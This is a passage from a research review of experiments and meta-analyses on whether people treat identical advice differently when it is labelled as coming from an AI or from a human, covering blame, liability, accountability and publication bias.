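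Expecting a review made people rely on the AI less. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, people who did not expect a review switched to its answer 79% of the time, and those who did expect one switched about 7 percentage points less often. Their final answers were also less accurate, at 78.2% compared with 80.9%. The review did not affect anyone's pay, so the people who expected one gave up about 14 cents each on average to look less dependent on the AI. In that group, 42 of 110 people said they felt uncomfortable about the call, compared with 27 of 110 in the other group.

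This is good evidence that social pressure can change how people use a machine's advice, because Almog assigned the review at random and paid people for accuracy. The pressure made people rely on the AI less, but that doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that people follow a machine to have an excuse. The researcher on the call was going to discuss how much participants had used the AI, and nobody asked them to explain an error. A judge who has released a dangerous defendant, by contrast, may be glad to show that she followed the recommendation.

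Almog points out that an AI recommendation leaves a lasting record, while it is hard to prove later what a co-worker said in a meeting. He thinks this makes people more self-conscious about using AI. The record could also help them defend themselves after a mistake, so its effect on reliance probably depends on how they expect others to use it. His experiment had no human adviser, and people might be just as embarrassed if someone counted how often they copied a colleague.

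### Liability before mock jurors

Courts judge whether a doctor met the standard of care, the treatment a competent doctor would have given. Legal scholars have argued that a doctor who follows an AI's advice to depart from that standard takes on more liability. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this claim in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults, who served as potential jurors. Each participant read one of four stories in which an AI recommended standard or nonstandard care and the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation. In every story, the doctor's decision harmed the patient.

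Doctors reduced their risk of liability by accepting an AI's advice to give standard care, according to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*. Doctors who gave standard care after rejecting an AI's advice to give nonstandard care got no similar protection. Standard care therefore seems to attract less liability when the AI recommended it than when the doctor chose it against the AI's advice.

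An earlier mock trial suggests that jurors may punish a doctor for going against a decision aid. For *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?*, Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2006) sent a DVD of a realistic malpractice trial to 1,000 adults eligible for jury service, and 655 returned usable answers. In the trial, a doctor had to diagnose a possible case of appendicitis. Of the jurors, 249 decided that he had failed to meet the standard of care, and these jurors wanted harsher punishment if he had used an aid and gone against its advice.

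Arkes and colleagues also reported more verdicts against the doctor when the aid had indicated appendicitis and he ignored it. This finding needs more caution because it depends on a particular combination of three factors and comes from a conference abstract. In Pezzo and Pezzo's experiment, ignoring an aid did not increase the fault assigned. If the extra punishment is real, it is the kind of added penalty that changed the manager's decision in the example, where an additional 10% was enough.

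The protection also depends on how the doctor uses the machine. Penn State announced a study by Michael Bruno and researchers from two other universities on how a clinician's use of AI affects mock jurors' views of liability. Nearly 75% of the jurors thought a radiologist who reviewed a scan once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% when the radiologist reviewed it twice, although the conclusion was equally wrong. Jurors apparently want evidence of independent judgment, so a doctor who agrees with a program at once may be less protected than one who agrees after a second look.

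These results come from American adults imagining that they were jurors. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) examines the same question in legal systems where court-appointed experts decide on liability. Experts may care more than jurors do about whether the treatment was medically sound, and less about whether the doctor followed a computer's advice.

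Mock jurors' judgments can show how much liability a doctor would face, but not whether she would change her decision to avoid it. Every story in Tobia's experiment also had an AI adviser, so the experiment can't show whether jurors would treat a human's advice differently. They might think a doctor who rejects a senior colleague's advice is at least as reckless as one who rejects an AI's. In Gaube's experiment, physicians followed wrong diagnoses about as often under either label, but no patient could sue, so the experiment can't show how the threat of a lawsuit would have affected their decisions.

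### Sharing a selfish choice or a lie

Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019), in *Sharing responsibility with a machine*, tested whether people behave more selfishly when they decide together with a machine. They used a version of the dictator game, in which people decide how to divide money between themselves and someone who has no say. Either two people or a person and a machine made the decision jointly. The kind of partner had no significant effect on how responsible or guilty people felt, and only a small and insignificant effect on their choices.

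This evidence is more relevant than evidence from imagined scenarios because the choices had real consequences for another person. But sharing a decision with a partner differs from taking advice. An adviser is harder to blame than a partner because the person advised makes the final choice.

In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib and colleagues, 2024), participants rolled a die in private and earned more money by reporting a higher number. Before reporting, some read advice that encouraged either honesty or dishonesty, written by an AI or by people. Dishonest advice led to more dishonest reports, whoever had written it, while honest advice did not make people more honest. Telling participants whether an AI or a human had written the advice made no difference to their behaviour.

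Participants in the die task know which number they rolled, so the adviser's accuracy is irrelevant. In almost every other label experiment, beliefs about accuracy complicate the results. Here the advice can only offer encouragement or an excuse. If people found a machine a much better or much worse excuse than a person, knowing the source should have changed how often they lied. The lack of a difference is therefore evidence against the strong forms of both predictions, at least for small, anonymous lies. It is weaker evidence about blame from others, because nobody could catch an individual participant lying or ask for an explanation.

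### Accountability as a moderator

People who expect to justify a decision may choose an adviser whose advice is easy to defend. Accountability would then moderate the label effect, changing its size or direction. In the accounting working paper *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) tested this with 410 online workers.

Participants estimated the value of a house that they imagined owning. Some needed the estimate to decide whether to sell, and others had to report it on a loan application, which a lender would presumably check. All then received an estimate 6% below their own first one, labelled as coming from either Val Jones, a leading estate agent, or eValEstate, a website that used statistical models. Half the participants also learned that 90% of the adviser's estimates were within $5,000 of the sale price. The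 table shows the weight of advice. The agent's two figures for the selling decision are approximate, calculated from the published averages.

| Purpose of the estimate | Adviser | No accuracy rate given | Accuracy rate of 90% given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to sell | Agent | about 0.57 | about 0.67 |
| | Algorithm | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Loan application | Agent | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| | Algorithm | 0.72 | 0.70 |

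For the selling decision, people gave the two advisers similar weight, and they gave both more weight when they knew the accuracy rate. For the loan application, an accountable task, people who were not told the accuracy rate showed algorithm appreciation, giving the algorithm 0.14 more weight than the agent. Those who read one sentence stating the rate showed algorithm aversion, giving the agent 0.09 more weight than the algorithm.

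Aghazadeh and colleagues explain the first result by suggesting that people who have to report a value may want advice that does not look biased. In a further experiment, 101 people chose an adviser for the loan application. Of those told to be objective, 54% chose the algorithm, compared with 37% of those told to be accurate. Participants thought the human was more prone to bias and the algorithm more prone to error. This supports a version of the excuse prediction in which people can use a machine's advice to defend themselves against suspicion of bias, but not against the charge of relying on something unreliable.

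Aghazadeh and colleagues explain the second result by suggesting that people who expect questions pay more attention to the fact that 90% is less than 100%, and hold this against the algorithm more than against the agent. But the algorithm's advice already had a weight of 0.72 without the accuracy figure, so there was less room for an increase. Participants might also have assumed that a leading website was about 90% accurate anyway, while the agent's record was news to them. Aghazadeh and colleagues think the limited room for an increase is a less likely explanation, because the accuracy figure made the agent seem more credible in the loan condition but did not do the same for the algorithm.

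The statistical evidence for moderation is weak. The test of whether purpose, adviser and accuracy information interact in this way has a reported p-value of 0.02, but that value is one-tailed. The usual two-tailed value would be just under 0.05.

It is also uncertain whether accountability caused the difference. People with the loan application reported only slightly more concern about justifying their use of the advice (3.82 against 3.44 out of 7). They received $1 for taking part, and no lender would read their estimates. Overvaluing a house on a loan application may also mean giving false information, rather than just waiting longer for a buyer. People could prefer an algorithm for the loan application because they want to be honest, whether or not anyone will check.

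### An experiment that could separate responsibility from trust

Researchers have shown that responsibility accompanies some label effects, but not yet that it causes them. Promberger and Baron found a link between felt responsibility and the preference for a physician, but trust could explain it. The experiments on doctors and jurors show that people can reduce blame by following a machine, but they did not compare this with following a person. Almog randomly assigned social pressure but had no human label. Aghazadeh and colleagues varied the label together with a purpose that changed several things at once. Two teams, Kirchkamp and Strobel, and Leib and colleagues, compared humans with machines using real money and found no clear difference, but their participants faced little blame from others.

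A decisive experiment would vary the source label and the prospect of blame separately. Participants could answer questions for another person, who loses money whenever the answer is wrong. Before each question, they would choose whether to submit their own answer or the adviser's. They would not see the adviser's answer before choosing, so anchoring could not affect the choice. As in the example of the manager, they would know from practice that they were right 70% of the time and from the instructions that the adviser was right 60% of the time. Anyone who believed these figures and still chose the adviser would be accepting more errors, so a wish for accuracy could not explain the choice.

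Half the participants would face a reviewer after each error. The reviewer would see whether they had used the adviser, and whether it was a person or a program, and could then take away part of their pay. The others would lose a fixed amount after each error, equal to the reviewers' average deduction, and nobody would learn whether they had used an adviser. If people share blame with human advisers, they should choose the human more often than the program when they face a reviewer, and the difference should shrink or disappear when they don't. If a machine is a better excuse than a person, participants should choose the program more often when they face a reviewer. If the label effect were the same size with and without a reviewer, blame from others would not be its cause.

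The reviewers' deductions would also show whether participants' expectations were right. People might choose the program because they expect it to protect them, but reviewers might punish them more for using it.

Even without a reviewer, some label effect could remain because participants feel responsible toward the person who loses money. The researcher could test this by making some participants bear the whole loss themselves, which removes guilt toward someone else but leaves regret. The researcher would also need to ask participants how accurate they thought each adviser was, since people do not always believe the figures they read.

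This experiment would need a large sample. Suppose participants choose the adviser about half the time, and the label makes a difference of 10 percentage points with a reviewer and none without. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with one choice per person, the researcher would need nearly 800 people in each of the four main groups, or more than 3,000 altogether.

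## What the pooled studies show

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into an average and looks for reasons the results differ. Several large meta-analyses published in 2025 and 2026 compare people's responses to AI and to humans, and on average people slightly favour humans. But many of the pooled studies measured attitudes or stated intentions, and only some kept the advice identical, so these averages do not estimate the effect of the label alone.

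### How a meta-analysis combines studies

Studies use different scales, so researchers first convert each result to a standardized difference, d:

d = (average response to AI − average response to human) ÷ standard deviation

*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) reports results as d, the difference between the average responses to the two labels divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's responses vary. A negative d means that people favoured the human. In the first medical-advice experiment by Reis and colleagues, people rated identical advice as less reliable with an AI label than with a physician's, which gives a d of −0.28. If ratings follow a normal curve, a random reader who saw the physician label would give a higher rating than a random reader who saw the AI label about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if d were zero.

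The same preference can produce different values of d. In a study reported in *Me vs. the machine*, 283 people rated whether they would rather get advice from an AI (0) or a human (100) on ten topics, without reading any advice. Their average rating was 62.9, or 12.9 points above neutral, and the published d is 0.74 in favour of humans. Dividing 12.9 by the published standard deviation of 28 gives 0.46. The larger figure seems to come from averaging each person's ten ratings first, which reduces the standard deviation to about 17.5.

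To combine studies, researchers usually weight each one by

weight = 1 ÷ (standard error² + τ²)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across studies. If a study of 100 people finds a d of −0.50 and a study of 1,600 finds zero, their weighted average is −0.03 when τ is zero. If τ is 0.5, about what the consumer studies below show, the average is −0.23, almost halfway between the two results. When true effects vary this much, a small study counts nearly as much as a large one, and the average depends heavily on which studies the researchers include.

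### Capability and personalization

Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, analysed 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans and think the decision doesn't need to be tailored to an individual. According to MIT Sloan, coders rated each study's context on both points.

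People preferred AI where both conditions held (d = 0.27, 95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37) and humans elsewhere (d = −0.50, 95% confidence interval −0.63 to −0.37). MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as an example of a task for which people tend to favour AI, and therapy and job interviews as examples for which they tend to favour humans.

The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* reports a version of the analysis that divides contexts at the median rating on each dimension.

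| Perceived AI capability | Little need for personalization | Great need for personalization |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.20 | −0.36 |
| Low | −0.70 | −0.40 |

People preferred AI only when it seemed capable and the task did not need personalization, as Qin and colleagues predicted. But when AI seemed less capable, people were less averse to it for tasks that needed personalization, so that need does not always increase aversion. The estimates also predict the results of single studies poorly. For capable AI and impersonal tasks, the 80% prediction interval, which should contain the true effect in four out of five new studies, runs from −0.26 to 0.66.

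Another limitation is that the analysis used the coders' views in place of the participants'. Some of the studies are more than 20 years old, and participants may have thought AI was much more or much less capable than the coders did. Still, Qin and colleagues report in the supplement that ratings of how analytical or emotional a task was did not predict appreciation, which is some evidence that they chose useful dimensions.

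### Consumer responses

In *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela combined 440 effects from 76,142 people. The average d was −0.21, favouring humans. The accompanying result tables, *Descriptive Statistics*, give a τ (the standard deviation of true effects) of about 0.5. If true effects follow a normal curve, about a third of them favour AI.

People responded much more negatively to robots (−0.83) than to AI described as algorithms (−0.24), assistants (−0.22) or systems (−0.17). But only 13 effects involved robots, and Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation for robots than for algorithms. Among areas of use, transportation (−0.80, from seven effects) and law and public safety (−0.45) had the most negative averages, while operations and management averaged −0.12.

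Zehnle and colleagues conclude that effects shrink in more realistic studies. Their tables support this only weakly when each feature of a study is considered separately. The average effect was −0.14 in studies that measured behaviour and −0.23 in the others. It was −0.16 when participants had real incentives and −0.22 when they did not. Neither difference is significant, and field studies had a slightly more negative average than the rest. Li and colleagues, however, found significantly greater acceptance of AI when participants could earn extra rewards, a difference of 0.36 after adjusting for other features.

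### Why the averages differ

Li and colleagues report an average d of −0.15 (95% interval −0.22 to −0.08) from 287 effects and 119,358 people. Zehnle's average is −0.21, and its interval (−0.29 to −0.14) overlaps widely with Li's. Qin's −0.50 is much larger, but it leaves out the contexts in which people preferred AI. Weighting Qin's four groups by their number of samples gives a rough overall average of −0.26, or −0.20 without eight outliers. The three meta-analyses therefore agree fairly well on the average.

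Different inclusion rules could explain what remains. Li and colleagues accepted only experiments and quasi-experiments from peer-reviewed outlets in the top half of their field by impact. Qin and colleagues included unpublished work and many human factors studies, including those by Dzindolet, Madhavan and Merritt. They also included studies of passengers in self-driving cars, applicants in automated job interviews and customers served by robots, none of whom were weighing advice. Zehnle's effects come mainly from research on information systems, marketing and management.

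The average also depends on which humans the AI is compared with. Experts were the comparison for 81% of Zehnle's effects, and those effects averaged −0.27, while effects measured against non-experts averaged 0.01. An equal mix of the two would have averaged about −0.13 without any change in people's opinions of AI.

### Judging advice and acting on it

The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that separates bystanders, who only evaluate advice, from decision-makers, who must choose whether to follow it. Bystanders showed no significant preference, but decision-makers generally preferred human advice, though less strongly when a decision felt remote from their own lives.

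Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, seem to find the reverse. They pool 943 effects from 327 studies of robots, chatbots and algorithms in marketing roles, and conclude that customers are sceptical of automated agents but choose or buy from them much as they would human agents.

This conflict arises partly because people were judging different things. The bystanders judged the content of the advice, whereas Gelbrich's sceptical customers judged the agent, for example how warm or trustworthy it seemed. Participants in Böhm's experiments also distinguished between an AI author and its advice. The disagreement about action is harder to explain. Accepting a recommendation about one's health may feel riskier than buying something from a chatbot, but neither meta-analysis was designed to test this.

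The other meta-analyses do not settle whether attitudes or behaviour show more aversion.

| Comparison | Qin and colleagues | Zehnle and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes and behaviour | Appreciation stronger in attitudes | Feelings −0.31, beliefs −0.11, behaviour −0.22 | Attitudes −0.12, behaviour −0.17 |
| Separate groups and the same people | Appreciation stronger with separate groups | Separate groups −0.19, same people −0.38 | No clear difference after adjustment |

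Li and colleagues' figures for attitudes and behaviour do not differ significantly, but acceptance was 0.27 lower for behaviour after adjustment for other features of the studies. Their "behaviour" category is loose, because it includes intentions to use AI. Zehnle and colleagues count 131 effects as behavioural responses but only 67 as coming from a behavioural measure, probably because they include intentions too.

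In a between-subjects design, separate groups respond to the AI and the human, while in a within-subjects design the same people respond to both. Qin's and Zehnle's results fit the idea that comparing the two directly shifts preferences toward humans. But the within-subjects studies may also have used different tasks, and their d can be larger only because the researchers divided by a smaller standard deviation, as in the survey of ten topics.

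### Identical advice and wrong advice

A search of arXiv and PubMed found no meta-analysis restricted to experiments that give identical advice under a human or a machine label. Qin, Zehnle and Li did not test whether identical advice changed the results, or whether the advice was wrong. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 effects, but it compared the performance of human-AI combinations with that of humans or AI alone.

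The closest substitute for a comparison of identical advice is a group of 102 effects in Zehnle's data for which the coders judged that the AI and the human performed equally well. These effects averaged −0.23, so differences in performance do not explain all of the aversion. But advisers who perform equally well can still give different advice, and a participant's attitude to them may not depend on any particular recommendation.

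Aversion also seems weaker when AI only advises. In Li's data, 153 of the 287 effects concerned AI that carried out a task itself, and after adjustment, people accepted such AI less than AI advisers, by 0.34. Zehnle and colleagues found an average effect of −0.28 for AI with extensive autonomy but only −0.05 for AI with limited autonomy, which was not significantly different from zero. An average across all uses of AI therefore probably overstates people's reluctance to take its advice.

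None of these figures can show whether a machine label leads to more commission errors. To find out, researchers would have to pool error rates under both labels. Gaube's experiment could measure the label's effect on radiologists' errors only to within about 12 percentage points either way. Pooling six experiments of that size could narrow this to about 5 points if the true effect were the same in all of them.

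Zehnle and colleagues have published their dataset and accept new effects through *Welcome To Our Meta-Analysis Online Repository*, so other researchers could build on it by adding codes for identical advice and for wrong advice.

### Publication bias

Studies with significant results are more likely to be published, and this publication bias could exaggerate both aversion and appreciation in research on source labels. If the label has no effect, a study with 50 people per group will find a significant difference only when the observed d happens to be beyond about 0.4 in either direction. If only those studies were published, half would report aversion and half appreciation, with an average size of about 0.47. The overall average would still be near zero, but the literature would seem to contain two strong effects.

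Li and colleagues found little publication bias using four methods, including Egger's test, which checks whether small studies report systematically different effects from large ones. Such tests are less reliable when true effects vary widely, as they do here, and might miss bias that adds extreme results in both directions. Their inclusion rules also prevented a direct comparison with unpublished work.

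Qin and colleagues could compare published and unpublished studies in the three groups of contexts where people preferred humans, and the results were mixed. When the task needed personalization, published studies showed less aversion to AI than unpublished ones if the AI seemed capable (effects were 0.82 higher), but more aversion if it seemed less capable (0.83 lower). The third group showed no significant difference. Published and unpublished studies may also differ in their tasks and methods, so these gaps do not prove publication bias, but they make the size of the average effects less certain.

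### Samples and changing acceptance

Online samples produced 58% of Zehnle's effects. Their average was −0.26, compared with −0.16 for other samples, a difference that could be due to chance. In Li's data, 217 of the 287 effects came from English-speaking countries, where acceptance was 0.19 higher after adjustment. The averages may not apply to professionals at work or to people in other countries.

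Both Zehnle and Li found that responses to AI have become less negative.

| Publication period | All responses | Beliefs, such as judgments of competence | Feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.09 |
| 2010–2014 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.72 |
| 2015–2019 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.60 |
| From 2020 | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.17 |

These figures come from Zehnle and colleagues, who pooled studies from as late as 2023. By then, people on average thought AI was about as competent as humans but still felt less positive about it.

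Part of the increase probably reflects changes in the research. Li and colleagues, who adjusted for tasks and study designs, estimate that acceptance rose by 0.02 a year. At that rate, it would have risen by about 0.1 between Zehnle's last two periods, not by 0.3. More recent studies may have used tasks or comparators that were more favorable to AI.

The meaning of "AI" has also changed. Qin's latest studies appeared in 2022, so their participants were responding to machines from before ChatGPT was in general use. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) notes that studies of algorithmic advice typically present it in a fixed form, such as a number or a short recommendation. Someone who reads "AI" in 2026 may think instead of a chatbot they use every day and can question. Li and colleagues found that people accepted general-purpose AI, such as ChatGPT, more than specialised AI, by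 0.28 after adjustment, although only 37 effects involved general-purpose systems.

If people now think AI is more capable, Qin's framework predicts a large change in how they respond to it, even if their underlying attitudes stay the same. For impersonal tasks, the median-based averages are −0.70 where AI seems less capable and 0.20 where it seems more capable. Responses to AI on such a task could therefore shift from strong aversion to mild appreciation if people came to see AI as more capable at it.

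In *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, Miederer, Gelbrich and colleagues (2026) added studies published after June 2023 to Gelbrich's dataset and still found that people perceived automated agents more negatively than human ones. The gap was smaller for tasks where the agent might perform badly, such as giving financial advice, and larger where bystanders might see the customer struggle.

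To separate a change in attitudes from a change in what the label means, researchers could repeat a 2019 experiment with its original advice and wording. They could give other participants the same advice labelled as coming from "an AI chatbot", and ask everyone what kind of machine they had imagined.
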